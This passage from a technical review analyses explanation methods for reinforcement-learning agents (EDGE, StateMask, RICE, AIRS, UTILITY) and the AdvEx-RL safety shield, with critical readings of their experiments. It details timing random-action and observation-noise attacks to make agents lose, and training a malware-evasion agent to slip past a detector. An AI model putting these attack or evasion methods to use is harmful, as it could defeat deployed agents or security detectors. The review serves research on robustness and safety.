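EDGE predicted the result correctly in 99.9% of test episodes in Pong, 99.2% in *You Shall Not Pass* and 99.7% in *Kick and Defend*. An attention network did almost as well, with 99.9%, 99.1% and 98.3%. The record includes the end of the game, which makes the result easier to predict. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE gave the most weight to the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Those steps show that the agent lost, but some of them may come too late to change the result. *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* (Yu, Chen and Lin, 2023) also uses Pong to show that some steps come too late, since nothing the agent does after the ball has passed the paddle can change the outcome.

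Testing for causes requires an intervention. Guo and colleagues take the K steps with the largest weights and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run, substitute random actions until it ends, and then let the agent finish the game by itself. Simply editing the actions in the record wouldn't do, because the states that followed would no longer be ones the game could have produced. The fidelity score is

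log(p_l) − log(p_d)

where p_l is the length of the run divided by the length of the episode, and p_d is the change in final reward divided by the largest change possible. Lower is better. Suppose the run covers 10 steps of 200, so p_l = 0.05, and the random actions change the reward by half the maximum, so p_d = 0.5. The score is log(0.05) − log(0.5) = log(0.1), or about −2.3. An explanation that needed 40 steps to do the same damage would score log(0.4), about −0.9.

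EDGE had the lowest score in all three games for every choice of K. It also did better than ranking steps by the agent's value network, which measures how well the game is going rather than how much the current step contributes.

The score measures damage per step, so a single step that changes the reward by 5% of the maximum also scores −2.3, although an engineer would care much more about the ten steps that change it by 50%. The score also ignores every marked step outside the longest run, and Guo and colleagues suggest using several runs as a possible improvement. EDGE scored better than the other explanation methods they tested, but they did not compare it with steps picked at random, so it is unclear how much better than chance any of the methods is.

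The supplement to *EDGE* also reports a study in which 30 people had to tell a well-trained runner from one that had adapted too closely to a single opponent. Of the 15 people given EDGE's explanations, 11 chose correctly, compared with 10 of the 15 given the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues. When all 30 saw both kinds of explanation for the same episodes, 21 found EDGE more helpful for understanding why the agent had won or lost. The study didn't check whether the participants' understanding was correct.

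### Forcing random moves at 30 steps

If a few steps decide a game, an attacker who controls the agent at those steps should be able to make it lose. Guo and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes that the agent had won, explained them, and listed the 30 step numbers most often identified as decisive. They then ran 500 new games and forced the agent to take a random action whenever the game reached a step on the list. This action attack is very simple because the attacker can time it with a step counter, without watching the game.

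They repeated the attack with lists of steps from four other methods, which also predict the final reward with a recurrent network. Rudder divides the predicted reward among the steps. The saliency method uses gradients, as in the Atari maps, but computes them for time steps instead of pixels. The attention network uses its attention scores to measure each step's importance, and the rationale net learns to select a subset of steps before predicting the reward.

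| Steps chosen by | Pong | *You Shall Not Pass* | *Kick and Defend* |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | −65.47 | −35.13 | −43.47 |
| Attention | −25.27 | −33.93 | −41.20 |
| Saliency | −30.33 | −29.33 | −37.87 |
| Rationale net | −29.20 | −30.00 | −7.13 |
| Rudder | −19.93 | −32.53 | −21.80 |

The figures are changes in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. In Pong, attacking the steps EDGE chose lowered the win rate more than twice as much as attacking those chosen by any other method. Even with only 10 steps attacked, the win rate fell by 61.87 points with EDGE and by 13.20 with the best of the other methods. Since the attack works on games of Pong that were new to EDGE, the decisive moments must occur at much the same step numbers from game to game.

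The comparison with saliency in Pong is less fair than it looks, because the saliency method used gradients from a network that had hardly learned the task, and such gradients can explain little. The network predicted a win almost every time and couldn't distinguish losses from wins, but it scored 88.9% because most of the games were wins.

In the two humanoid games, EDGE's advantage mostly disappears. Its lead over attention could easily be chance (p-values of 0.35 and 0.28), and in *You Shall Not Pass* only its lead over the rationale net was statistically significant. The runner in that game lost 9.60 points with 10 steps attacked, 29.33 with 20 and 35.13 with 30. A humanoid has to keep its balance all the time, so random movements probably hurt it at almost any moment.

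Even in Pong, a much simpler rule nearly matched EDGE. The rule, proposed in 2017, attacks the agent at the steps with the largest gap between the probabilities of its most and least likely actions. With 30 steps attacked, the agent lost 62.33 points, which was not significantly different from the loss under EDGE. With 10 steps, it lost 50.34 points under the rule and 61.87 under EDGE. Unlike EDGE, the rule needs the agent's action probabilities, so it can't be used on a policy that outputs an action directly.

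So the attack is good evidence that EDGE found the decisive steps in Pong, but weak evidence that it did so in the other games. Like forcing the robot to step sideways in the gap, the attack shows little about mistakes in the policy.

### Learning when to attack by trial and error

An attacker can also learn the right moments directly, without an explanation. Yu and colleagues train a second policy that observes the game and decides at each step whether to attack. Its reward is

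−R(s, a) − λb

where R is the agent's reward, b is 1 if it attacks and 0 otherwise, and λ is a price per attack. They prove that setting a price is equivalent to setting a limit on the number of attacks, although the price for a given limit has to be found by experiment. If the price is too high, the policy never attacks.

Unlike EDGE's attack, theirs alters what the agent observes, by adding imperceptible noise to the latest frame. In Pong, the learned policy attacked 3.9% of the steps and brought the agent's score down from 18.4 to −21.0, the lowest possible. The same number of attacks at random steps left the score at 15.4, and the probability-gap rule brought it to −11.4. In Riverraid, where the policy attacked 17.9% of steps, the agent scored 446, compared with 8,981 for random steps and 3,495 for the rule. These results come from only ten test games each, but the differences are very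 large. Unlike EDGE's results, they include a random control, so they show that timing alone can determine whether an attack does a little damage or a lot.

Yu and colleagues also explain why fixed rules fall short. A rule based on Q-values relies on the agent's estimate of how much a decision matters, which assumes the agent will be free to follow its policy afterwards. An attacker who plans to attack again can benefit from an early attack that looks unimportant. The paper's example is a small game with three decisions and a limit of two attacks. The rules select the last two decisions, but attacking the first and third does the most harm.

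The method works best when the attacker has the agent's weights. When Yu and colleagues computed the noise from a substitute agent instead, the learned timing helped only in Pong, and in the other games no method beat choosing steps at random. Training the attack policy also takes at least 10 million frames of play against the agent. EDGE needs a lot of data too, up to 4.3 million steps in Pong, but it can use recordings of ordinary play. EDGE also produces a list that an engineer can read, while the attack policy is another neural network whose choices would need interpreting.

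### A lookup table for lost games

To patch the agent, Guo and colleagues filled a lookup table with actions that override the agent's own. For each lost game, they used the explanation to find five consecutive decisive steps, replayed the game ten times with random actions there, and stored the states and actions from any replay that ended in a win.

| Steps chosen by | Pong | *You Shall Not Pass* | *Kick and Defend* |
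|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |
| Rudder | +1.89 | +1.76 | +0.96 |
| Saliency | −1.13 | +0.92 | +1.17 |
| Attention | −0.58 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Rationale net | −3.66 | +1.68 | +1.21 |

These are again changes in win rate over 500 games, in percentage points. The gains are small, and in the humanoid games the matching rule is a likely reason. A state there is a list of 380 numbers, such as the positions and speeds of joints, and the agent treats two states as the same only if the differences between them add up to less than 0.0001. That is less than a millionth per number on average, so a runner whose knee is bent very slightly further than in the stored state gets no help. Each lost game also adds at most 50 entries to the table. Guo and colleagues argue that matches can still occur, because an agent's games start from similar states and follow the same policy, and they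 saw similar results with thresholds ten times larger and smaller. But *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reran this patch with EDGE's explanations and reported a gain of zero in both humanoid games.

States recur more often in Pong, which creates the opposite problem. The same state can occur in games the agent would lose and in games it would win, and the table overrides the agent in both. A stored action may also have won its replay by luck. The supplement gives this explanation for why some patches lowered the win rate. It fits the results when Guo and colleagues made the table bigger. With 10, 20 and 30 replays per lost game, EDGE's gain in Pong was 2.75, 4.84 and 0.80.

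As a remedy, they let the agent use the stored action with a probability of only 14%, the share of 500 unpatched games in which the agent met a stored state and went on to lose. The rationale net's loss then shrank from 3.66 points to 1.77, but EDGE's gain also fell, to 1.28. They also tried fine-tuning the policy on the stored actions, but this barely worked because the network often forgot what it had learned before.

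Some of these changes may be due to chance. According to the supplement's text, the saliency method found no winning replays in Pong, so its table was empty and its results were all zero. But the supplement's table of results lists losses of 1.13 to 2.38 points for this method. If the text is right, those losses are due to chance, and they are about as large as EDGE's gain. Chance differences of that size would be unsurprising, since a win rate between 80% and 90% measured over 500 games has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

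The patch therefore provides little additional support for EDGE's explanation. In *You Shall Not Pass*, EDGE's steps led to significantly better tables than the other methods' steps, but in *Kick and Defend* the rationale net did equally well, and in Pong EDGE's lead over Rudder was not significant. Nobody replayed lost games with random actions at randomly chosen steps, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the search alone.

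### Hiding the opponent at decisive steps

The best result for EDGE comes from a separate defence. Guo and colleagues used EDGE to explain games between the runner and the adversarial blocker of Gleave and colleagues. The steps where the blocker contorted itself on the ground had the largest weights in a game the runner lost, but similar steps had much less weight in a game it won. They concluded that the runner might do better if it couldn't see the blocker at those moments, so they hid the blocker from it only at the decisive steps.

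The runner's win rate rose by 35.30 points with the steps EDGE chose, compared with 25.42 for the rationale net, 25.10 for attention, 12.69 for saliency and 8.54 for Rudder. EDGE's lead over each was statistically significant. Only the choice of steps differed between methods, so the better result is evidence that EDGE located the harmful moments more accurately. Gleave and colleagues had already hidden the blocker for whole games, so the explanation contributed only the timing.

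Permanently hiding the blocker works far better against this adversary, raising the runner's win rate to 99%. If the runner in EDGE's test started from the 14% win rate that Gleave and colleagues measured, it still lost about half its games after the defence. Hiding the blocker only at certain steps should reduce the runner's skill against ordinary opponents less, but Guo and colleagues report results only against the adversary.

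If the runner goes blind at known times, a new blocker could also learn to fall over at other times, or to stand in the way while the runner can't see it. Guo and colleagues did not train a new blocker against the defended runner.

### Decisive for reward, not for safety

EDGE measures importance by the final reward, and none of these games has a separate safety cost. In *You Shall Not Pass* this makes little difference, because a runner who falls also loses. But if a delivery robot knocks someone over and still earns its full reward, the final reward gives EDGE no basis for marking the collision as important.

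An engineer could instead train the same model to predict an episode's total cost. The mathematics allows this, and Guo and colleagues already predict total reward in two simpler games that give rewards along the way. But training would be difficult because serious violations are rare. If an agent crashes in 2 episodes out of 100, a model that always predicts "no crash" is right 98% of the time, and its weights don't identify the steps that lead to a crash. The network behind the saliency method failed in this way in Pong, even though losses there were much more common than 2 in 100. To learn which steps matter, EDGE would need recordings of many crashes, which someone would first have to provoke.

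## StateMask and RICE: learning which steps can be randomised

EDGE searches recordings of finished games for the decisive steps, while StateMask finds them by making the agent act at random in many states and learning where this leaves the score unchanged. The decisive steps are those where the agent has to keep its own action. Cheng and colleagues introduced StateMask in 2023, partly because they considered EDGE's statistical model too limited for long episodes.

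In Pong, for example, the ball has to travel to the other side and back after the agent hits it, so the agent can move its paddle randomly for a while and rarely change who wins the point. If it is still moving randomly just before the ball arrives, it usually loses the point.

### Training a second network to blind the agent

The agent being explained stays fixed. A second network, the mask network, receives the same state as the agent and outputs 0 or 1. The agent's own action goes ahead if the output is 0, and a random action replaces it if the output is 1. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask network outputs 0.

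StateMask needs no access to the agent's weights or Q-values, but it must be able to query the agent for an action in any state that comes up. Because it scores states instead of step numbers, it can mark an approaching ball as important whether the ball arrives at step 40 or step 70.

The mask network is trained to

minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η is the average total reward, π̄ is the original agent and π is the agent with the mask applied. The easiest solution is never to randomise anything, which gives a difference of zero and explains nothing. Cheng and colleagues rule this out by requiring

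E[aᵉ] ≥ c

where aᵉ is the mask's output and c is the smallest acceptable share of randomised steps.

The absolute value makes training difficult. A simple algorithm would raise the masked agent's reward when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, and could swing back and forth forever. StateMask therefore limits each update. Suppose the original agent earns 80 on average and the masked agent earns 70. The next version of the mask must earn between 70 and 90, so it can't be further from 80 than before. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between the two agents' average rewards never grows if the update meets certain conditions. Their code approximates those conditions, and the gap shrank steadily in their training curves.

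The program also replaces the minimum share c with a bonus for randomising, but this bonus has zero weight in five of the ten test games. Even without the bonus, the mask could leave harmless steps random in those games, presumably because an untrained mask randomises often and training doesn't discourage this where it doesn't lower the reward. In Pong and *You Shall Not Pass*, changing the weight had little effect on fidelity.

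### Attacks in ten games

The ten tasks range from balancing a pole to the strategy game StarCraft II and DouDizhu, a Chinese card game for three players. The masked agent's average reward differed from the original agent's by a mean of 5.17% across the tasks, from 0% in pole balancing to 14.98% in DouDizhu. These differences are small, but they are hard to interpret without the share of steps randomised, because a mask that randomised no steps would give a difference of 0% on every task.

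The attacks are a better test. Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two methods that use the agent's value estimates. Value-max picks the states with the highest expected future reward, and LazyMDP picks the states where the best action is much better than the average one. For each method, they forced random actions at the 10% of steps it ranked highest, over 500 episodes, and repeated this three times.

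| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.04 | −0.40 | −36.17 | −84.90 |
| *You Shall Not Pass* | −2.64 | −14.80 | −28.87 | −35.93 |
| Connect 4 | −33.33 | −26.30 | −22.57 | −35.37 |
| DouDizhu | −0.25 | −18.60 | −25.20 | −29.94 |
| StarCraft II | −70.00 | −77.33 | −72.00 | −83.00 |

The figures are changes in win rate, in percentage points. StateMask lowered the win rate the most in all five games. Its lead was clear in Pong, but in Connect 4 and StarCraft II it was about the size of the variation between runs. Its lead was largest in Breakthrough, another board game, where the agent lost 88.73 points with StateMask and 18.90 with the next best method.

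The advantage of a better explanation shrinks when the attacker can interfere more often. With 30% of the steps attacked in *You Shall Not Pass*, the runner lost about 61.9 points under StateMask, Value-max and LazyMDP alike, probably because it no longer won any games. In StarCraft II, the figure was 97 points for all four methods.

StateMask also had the highest fidelity in all ten games on the test designed for EDGE. That test suits StateMask because it measures the effects of random actions, and only StateMask's mask is trained on those. A high score doesn't show that the same steps would be best for an attacker who deliberately chooses harmful actions. The attack table also has no row for randomly chosen steps. The team's next paper, on RICE, partly fills this gap by showing that StateMask had higher fidelity than random choice in eight other tasks.

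### EDGE's results the second time

EDGE's −2.64 in *You Shall Not Pass* is surprising, because the EDGE paper reported a loss of 35.13 points in the same game. The original attack targeted up to 30 fixed step numbers, while the later one targeted 10% of each episode, or 20 steps in a full 200-step game.

The number of steps attacked doesn't explain the difference. EDGE reported a loss of 29.33 points with 20 steps attacked. In the later test, the runner lost only 11.68 points with 30% of the steps attacked, which is 60 steps in a full-length game. The gap is smaller in *Kick and Defend*, where the loss was 37.25 points at 30%, compared with 43.47 originally. In Pong, the new loss of 63.04 points is within the original range of 61.87 to 65.47.

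EDGE's result in Pong held up in a second test, but its result in *You Shall Not Pass* did not. Misuse of EDGE is an unlikely cause, because three of its four designers also worked on StateMask. The difference may come from the recordings EDGE learned from, since a different set could produce a different list of steps.

### What 41 people preferred

Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of *Kick and Defend* with the important steps highlighted by each of the four methods, and asked them to choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. About 29% of the participants were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, and 20% had never heard of it. StateMask received 71% of the votes for a strong agent and 59% for a weaker one, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

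The study shows that people find StateMask's choices plausible, but it can't show that they understood the agent better, since nobody asked them to predict its behaviour or find a fault. Matching intuition may be a drawback when the agent does something strange. Most people would expect a Pong agent to watch the ball, and an explanation that confirmed this would have hidden the agent's dependence on the opponent's paddle, which Delfosse and colleagues discovered.

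### Patching by further training

The StateMask patch replays an episode up to the start of its most important steps and trains the agent from there until the game ends. This fine-tuning changes the original policy, unlike a lookup table or a shield.

The win rate rose by 1.87 percentage points in Pong, 2.42 in *You Shall Not Pass*, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. These gains are small, with the one in Pong equal to about nine games out of 500. The three repeats of the Pong test seem to have differed by only one game. Independent samples would be expected to vary more, so the repeats may have reused the same starting conditions.

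Weaker agents, taken from halfway through training, gained much more, but the choice of steps mattered less. In Breakthrough, the agent gained 69.00 points with StateMask's steps and 65.80 to 68.80 with the other methods' steps. In Connect 4, the gains were 37.60 with StateMask, 36.20 with LazyMDP and 24.80 with EDGE. An unfinished agent improves with practice from almost any important-looking position. Measuring how much the explanation contributed would require comparing these gains with those from ordinary further training and from practice starting at random positions.

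### RICE: restarting from a mixture of states

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, made both comparisons. They had noticed that training only from decisive states can make an agent worse, because it gets used to situations that it then doesn't reach by itself. RICE changes the training in three ways:

1. It trains a simpler mask network, which maximises the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for each randomised step.
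2. It starts some episodes at the normal beginning and others at the most important state of a recorded episode. A share of 25% or 50% for the important states worked best.
3. It gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it tries new behaviour instead of repeating its old habits.

RICE measures unfamiliarity by training one network to predict the output of another, which has fixed random weights. The prediction error is large in states the agent has rarely visited, and RICE uses this error as the extra reward. The reward shrinks as the agent explores and the predictions improve.

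The team tested RICE on four simulated robots and four applied tasks: driving a car through traffic, defending a computer network, mining cryptocurrency, and altering malicious programs to test whether a detector still catches them.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | From decisive states only | Mixture with random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
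| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Malware evasion (%) | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |

The fourth column shows scores for a control that the earlier studies lacked. This control runs the whole RICE procedure but picks the restart states at random from the states the agent visited. In driving, random states gave 11.72 and RICE's states gave 17.03, so the choice of states accounts for most of the improvement. This is the best evidence so far that locating decisive steps helps to correct an agent. The evidence is weaker in other tasks. For the HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, nearly all of the gain came from further training of any kind. In malware evasion, the difference between RICE's states and random states is about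 as large as the spread between runs.

The third column shows results for the StateMask patch, which lowered the driving score from 10.30 to 7.62. A separate run of the malware task shows why. The original agent evaded the detector 33.8% of the time. After training only from decisive states, it succeeded in 50.8% of tests that began in such states but in only 36.2% of tests from the normal start. Training from the mixture of starting states gave a rate of 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%.

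The driving score combines penalties for collisions and leaving the road with rewards for moving forward at a suitable speed, so a rise from 10.30 to 17.03 doesn't show how many crashes RICE prevented. Cheng and colleagues describe one crash in which the car changed lanes into the path of another and hit it. The mask marked the lane change, well before the impact, as the important step. After the extra training, the car took a different route and reached its destination.

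### A shortcut that can hide mistakes

The simpler mask network cut training time by 16.8% on average and had about the same fidelity as StateMask in RICE's eight tasks. However, it depends on the assumption that random actions do not improve on the agent's own in any state. Without this assumption, maximising the masked agent's reward is not equivalent to keeping the reward unchanged. Cheng and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a trained agent.

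The simpler mask fails where the agent makes a bad mistake. If a car always turns into a wall at one corner, random steering would do better there, so the mask earns more reward by randomising the turn and marks the agent's worst action as unimportant. StateMask's objective discourages this because it also counts it as an error when the masked agent does better than the original agent.

Cheng and colleagues had already seen this problem in the supplement to *StateMask*, where they tried nearly the same shortcut on four weaker agents. The masked agents played better than the originals, and the explanations had lower fidelity than StateMask's. In Breakthrough, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask. An engineer looking for an agent's failures should probably prefer StateMask, even though it is slower.

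RICE also needs an agent that already reaches most of the useful states. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the team started with an agent that hardly left the bottom. The explanation had nothing useful to mark, so RICE did no better than exploration alone. The team also notes that extra practice in a decisive state is wasted if the agent already acts perfectly there.

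### AIRS and faults in the reward

AIRS is a method from 2023 for explaining agents in security applications. Like EDGE, it learns from recordings to predict the final reward, but it gives every episode its own list of important steps. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, use a recurrent network to turn each state into a description xᵢ that includes what happened before. Two further networks then give the step a weight θ(xᵢ) and a value g(xᵢ), and the prediction is

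r = Σ θ(xᵢ) · g(xᵢ) + b

The weights show which steps mattered in that episode. In the RICE experiments, all four simulated robots did slightly better when training restarted from the steps AIRS picked than from random steps, but slightly worse than when it restarted from the steps RICE picked.

More interestingly, AIRS revealed two bugs in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks that spread through a computer network. Microsoft's security team acknowledged the findings.

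RICE's mask led to a similar discovery in the malware task. The agent often repeated one action several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first repetition as important. The designers traced this mismatch to the reward calculation, which compared each new version of the file with the original instead of the previous version. They corrected this, tripled the intermediate rewards, and trained a new agent, which evaded the detector 72.0% of the time instead of 42.2%. Because they made both changes at once, it is hard to say which one helped. The gain of 29.8 points depended on a person reading the explanation, unlike the gains from RICE's own training procedure on this task, which were 15.3 points in the main comparison and 34.4 in the separate run.

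### Successors in 2025 and 2026

A decisive step can be one the agent handles well. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, look for mistakes instead. They measure how far an action falls short of the best available one:

l(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over all actions a′. They then train the agent to avoid the actions with the largest shortfall. They also work out which reward function the agent's behaviour would be ideal for, compare it with the real one, and adjust the reward during training to correct the difference.

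In four simulated robot tasks with delayed rewards, UTILITY scored higher than RICE. The HalfCheetah agent, for example, scored 383 originally, 456 with RICE and 716 with UTILITY. Most of UTILITY's gain came from adjusting the reward, which alone gave 696. Avoiding the marked mistakes alone gave 422. This second part scored below RICE in all four tasks in Liu and Zhu's tables, although they write that it also beats RICE.

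UTILITY uses a cost and a budget, as safety methods do, but its cost penalises repeating mistakes that lose reward. In the room with the two tables, going ahead through the gap was worth 88.1 and the safe detour 80. A robot that chose the detour would have a shortfall of 8.1, so the method would train it to go through the gap.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) replaces the mask network with a language model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o reads a text description of each episode, picks the decisive states, suggests better actions and assigns extra rewards. In Pong, the full method raised the average result from 0.3 to 0.8, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, while RICE left it at 0.3. In a separate comparison where GPT-4o supplied the rewards in both cases, using the states it picked led to a score of 0.5 and using StateMask's led to 0.4, a difference no larger than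 the variation between runs. GPT-4o also had help, because its instructions explained how to catch the ball.

*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to several agents that share what they learn about which states matter. Other researchers look for the decisive steps that language-model agents take. *CARL* (2025) examined 294 states from a search agent answering questions. Letting the agent choose again had almost no effect on the result in more than half of these states and a large effect in about 10%. This supports StateMask's premise that a few steps decide most outcomes.

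Papers define critical states differently. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) calls a state critical if changing the policy there would bring a large gain, which is closer to UTILITY's idea of a mistake. *Critical-State RL* (2026) requires that the choice can be judged within a few turns. Two methods can therefore pick different "critical" steps in the same episode and each be right by its own definition.

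### Steps that are harmless to the score but dangerous

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should train a mask network on a real car or robot, because training makes the machine act at random. StateMask needs a simulator, and RICE needs one that can also return to a chosen state. Developers of such systems usually have a simulator, but the explanation is only as accurate as the simulation. For example, if the simulated floor is never slippery, random actions on it will look harmless.

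They also point out that good and bad steps can cancel out. If one move earns 10 points more than a random action would and another earns 10 fewer, randomising both leaves the total unchanged. The mask may then mark both as unimportant, including the bad move that an engineer would want to find.

Averaging causes a similar problem with rare states. If a state comes up in 1 game out of 100, randomising the action there lowers the win rate by only one percentage point, even if it turns every one of those games from a win into a loss. The masked agents in the ten tasks were off by 5.17% on average, so a mask could be wrong about such a state without the error showing in the total.

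The most serious safety problem is that the mask preserves only the reward. Suppose the robot in the room can bump into a table and carry on. The robot then loses about two points out of 90 for a random sideways step in the gap, one for the step and one for stepping back. A bonus for randomising could easily outweigh this loss. The mask would then mark the gap as a place where the robot can safely act at random, although every such step hits a table.

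An engineer could instead train a second mask to keep the safety cost unchanged. But a drop in collisions at one point could still cancel out a rise at another, and the mask would have to cause many simulated collisions to learn where they happen. xSRL avoids this cancellation by estimating each action's future cost separately from its reward.

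## AdvEx-RL: a safety policy learned from an adversary

A critic that estimates future safety cost has to learn from accidents, and a well-trained agent has few of them. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a second agent to cause accidents on purpose. Their method, AdvEx-RL, has three stages:

1. An adversarial policy learns to run up as much safety cost as it can.
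2. A safety policy learns to act differently from the adversary.
3. A shield uses the adversary's critic to check each action the agent proposes, and the safety policy takes over if the estimated cost is too high.

AdvEx-RL doesn't change the agent's own policy, called the task policy, which can come from any algorithm. It uses no explanations, so its results show how much safety a shield and a safety policy can provide without them. Two of AdvEx-RL's three designers later worked on xSRL, which reuses the adversary as an attacker and the safety policy as a patch.

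### Training an agent to fail

The adversary acts in the same environment as the agent, but it collects cost instead of reward. It learns with soft actor-critic, or SAC, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour:

maximise E[c(s, a) + α · H(π_adv(· | s))]

Here c is the cost, α sets the size of the entropy bonus, and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the adversary spreads its choices. Without the bonus, the adversary might find one kind of accident and keep repeating it.

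SAC also trains a critic, Q_adv(s, a), which estimates the future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and the adversary controls every later step. Q_adv is therefore more pessimistic than Q_risk, which estimates the cost if the agent follows its own policy.

In the room with two tables, an adversary can always hit a table eventually. If it needs k more moves to hit one, Q_adv is 0.9ᵏ, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and ignoring slips and the entropy bonus. The critic therefore measures roughly how close the robot is to the nearest possible accident. Because this doesn't depend on how well the robot steers, the critic can be used with any task policy. It also suits an action attack, in which an adversary takes some of the steps.

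The drawback is excessive caution. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, warn that a critic can rate even a careful action as unsafe if reckless actions follow it in the training data. Rahman and colleagues train their critic on such data and rely on a threshold chosen for each environment to keep the shield from intervening constantly.

### Why being unlike the worst policy isn't enough

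The safety policy's first objective is to be as different as possible from the adversary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the difference:

D_KL(π_safe ‖ π_adv) = E[log π_safe(a | s) − log π_adv(a | s)]

where the average is over the states and actions that the safety policy produces. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as the safety policy chooses actions that the adversary rarely takes. Rahman and colleagues state a theorem that increasing this divergence reduces the probability of a safety violation. They make three assumptions:

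- The adversary has explored enough to be optimal.
- In every state, some action can lead to a neighbouring safe state.
- In a safe state next to an unsafe one, the available action has some chance of causing a violation.

The second assumption fails for a car that is already too close to a wall to stop in time. It's also weak as written, because "can" means any probability above zero, so an action that rescues the agent once in a thousand attempts would satisfy it.

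Even with all three assumptions, the theorem doesn't follow. Suppose the robot is in the gap, with a table on each side, and can steer anywhere from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). SAC normally draws such actions from a bell curve with a single peak, so the adversary has to favour one table. Say its curve is centred on −1 with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. If the safety policy's curve has the same width, the divergence is

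(distance between the centres)² / (2σ²)

Driving straight on gives 1 / 0.5 = 2 and steering hard right gives 4 / 0.5 = 8, so the policy least like the adversary steers hard right, into the other table.

The proof fails at the step that links divergence to cost. This step uses a result from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derives such a result for a special reward, calculated from how often the expert and the imitator visit each state and action. An imitator maximizes this reward by matching the expert. Rahman and colleagues treat the adversary as the expert and replace the special reward with the safety cost, but a real safety cost need not take that form. The argument shows that a policy far from the adversary is a poor copy of it, but such a policy could still crash in a different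 way.

The same step contains a second slip. The formula in the proof equals −D_KL(π_adv ‖ π), but the theorem concerns D_KL(π ‖ π_adv), and the two divergences can differ greatly.

### Adding an estimate of cost

Rahman and colleagues recognise that the safety policy must also bring the agent to a safe state, and they revise the objective to include the expected cost. From their description, the new objective is

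maximise E[log π_safe(a | s) − log π_adv(a | s) − Q_est(s, a)]

The paper prints log π_adv with a plus sign, which would reward the safety policy for choosing the actions the adversary is most likely to take. This is probably a misprint, since according to the text the safety policy should still diverge from the adversary.

A network learns Q_est by matching it to

c(s) + γ · Q_adv(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the safety policy would take there. The estimate is low if the agent moves to a place from which even the adversary would need a long time to cause an accident.

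This can correct the mistake in the gap, but only if the cost is large enough. Suppose a collision costs 1. Steering right hits the table at once, so it scores about 8 − 1 = 7. Driving straight on leaves the adversary one move from a collision, so it scores about 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the safety policy still steers into the table. If a collision costs 100, the scores are 8 − 100 = −92 and 2 − 90 = −88, and the policy drives straight on. In this example, the divergence favors the crash and only the cost estimate counters it. The printed objective has no separate weight to balance the two.

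Rahman and colleagues collect episodes using the adversary, the task policy or random actions, and train the safety policy from the states in those episodes. If it trained only from its own safe states, it would rarely encounter an emergency.

### A shield decision and a deadlock

The shield's rule is

if Q_adv(s, a) > T, replace a with an action from π_safe(s)

where T is the threshold. Suppose T is 0.7 and the robot is approaching the gap, four moves from the nearest table. Its task policy proposes "ahead", which would leave the adversary three moves from a collision. Q_adv is then 0.9³ = 0.73, so the shield blocks the action. The safety policy substitutes "back", which leaves five moves and has a value of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The rule checks only the task policy's proposal, so a bad substitute would go through unchecked.

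The robot is now five moves from the table. The task policy again proposes "ahead", which leaves four moves. That move has a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the shield allows it, and the robot returns to the square where the shield stopped it before. The result is a deadlock in which the two policies send the robot back and forth between these squares until time runs out.

Raising the threshold T to 0.75 only moves the deadlock one square closer to the tables. T must be at least 0.9 for the robot to get through the gap, and at that level the shield blocks only moves that would hit a table directly.

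Rahman and colleagues point out that a deadlock can be a safe temporary outcome for an expensive robot, because someone can rescue it. They looked for deadlocks in 100,000 test episodes, with action attacks at rates from 0 to 100%, and found none for AdvEx-RL or any of the methods they compared it with. Their detector looked 20 steps ahead for a repeating cycle, so it could miss longer cycles or an agent that wanders without repeating itself. Random noise in the movements also helps an agent escape a loop that would trap the robot in the example.

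### Tests in mazes and obstacle courses

The main tests used Maze, Navigation 1 and Navigation 2, three simulated tasks from earlier work on Recovery RL. In each, the agent sees only its position on a flat surface and must reach a goal without touching an obstacle, a wall or the boundary. A collision ends the episode. Rahman and colleagues also tested AdvEx-RL in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards, but the results in the body of their paper come from the navigation tasks.

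The evaluation compared AdvEx-RL with seven baselines. One was plain SAC, which ignores safety. Reward Penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation, while RCPO subtracts an amount proportional to the estimated risk. Lagrangian Relaxation adjusts the weight on risk during training, and RSPO gradually reduces that weight to zero. The other two were SQRL and the version of Recovery RL that doesn't use a model of the environment.

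Two percentages measure performance. Safety(%) is 100 if an episode has no violation. Otherwise it is

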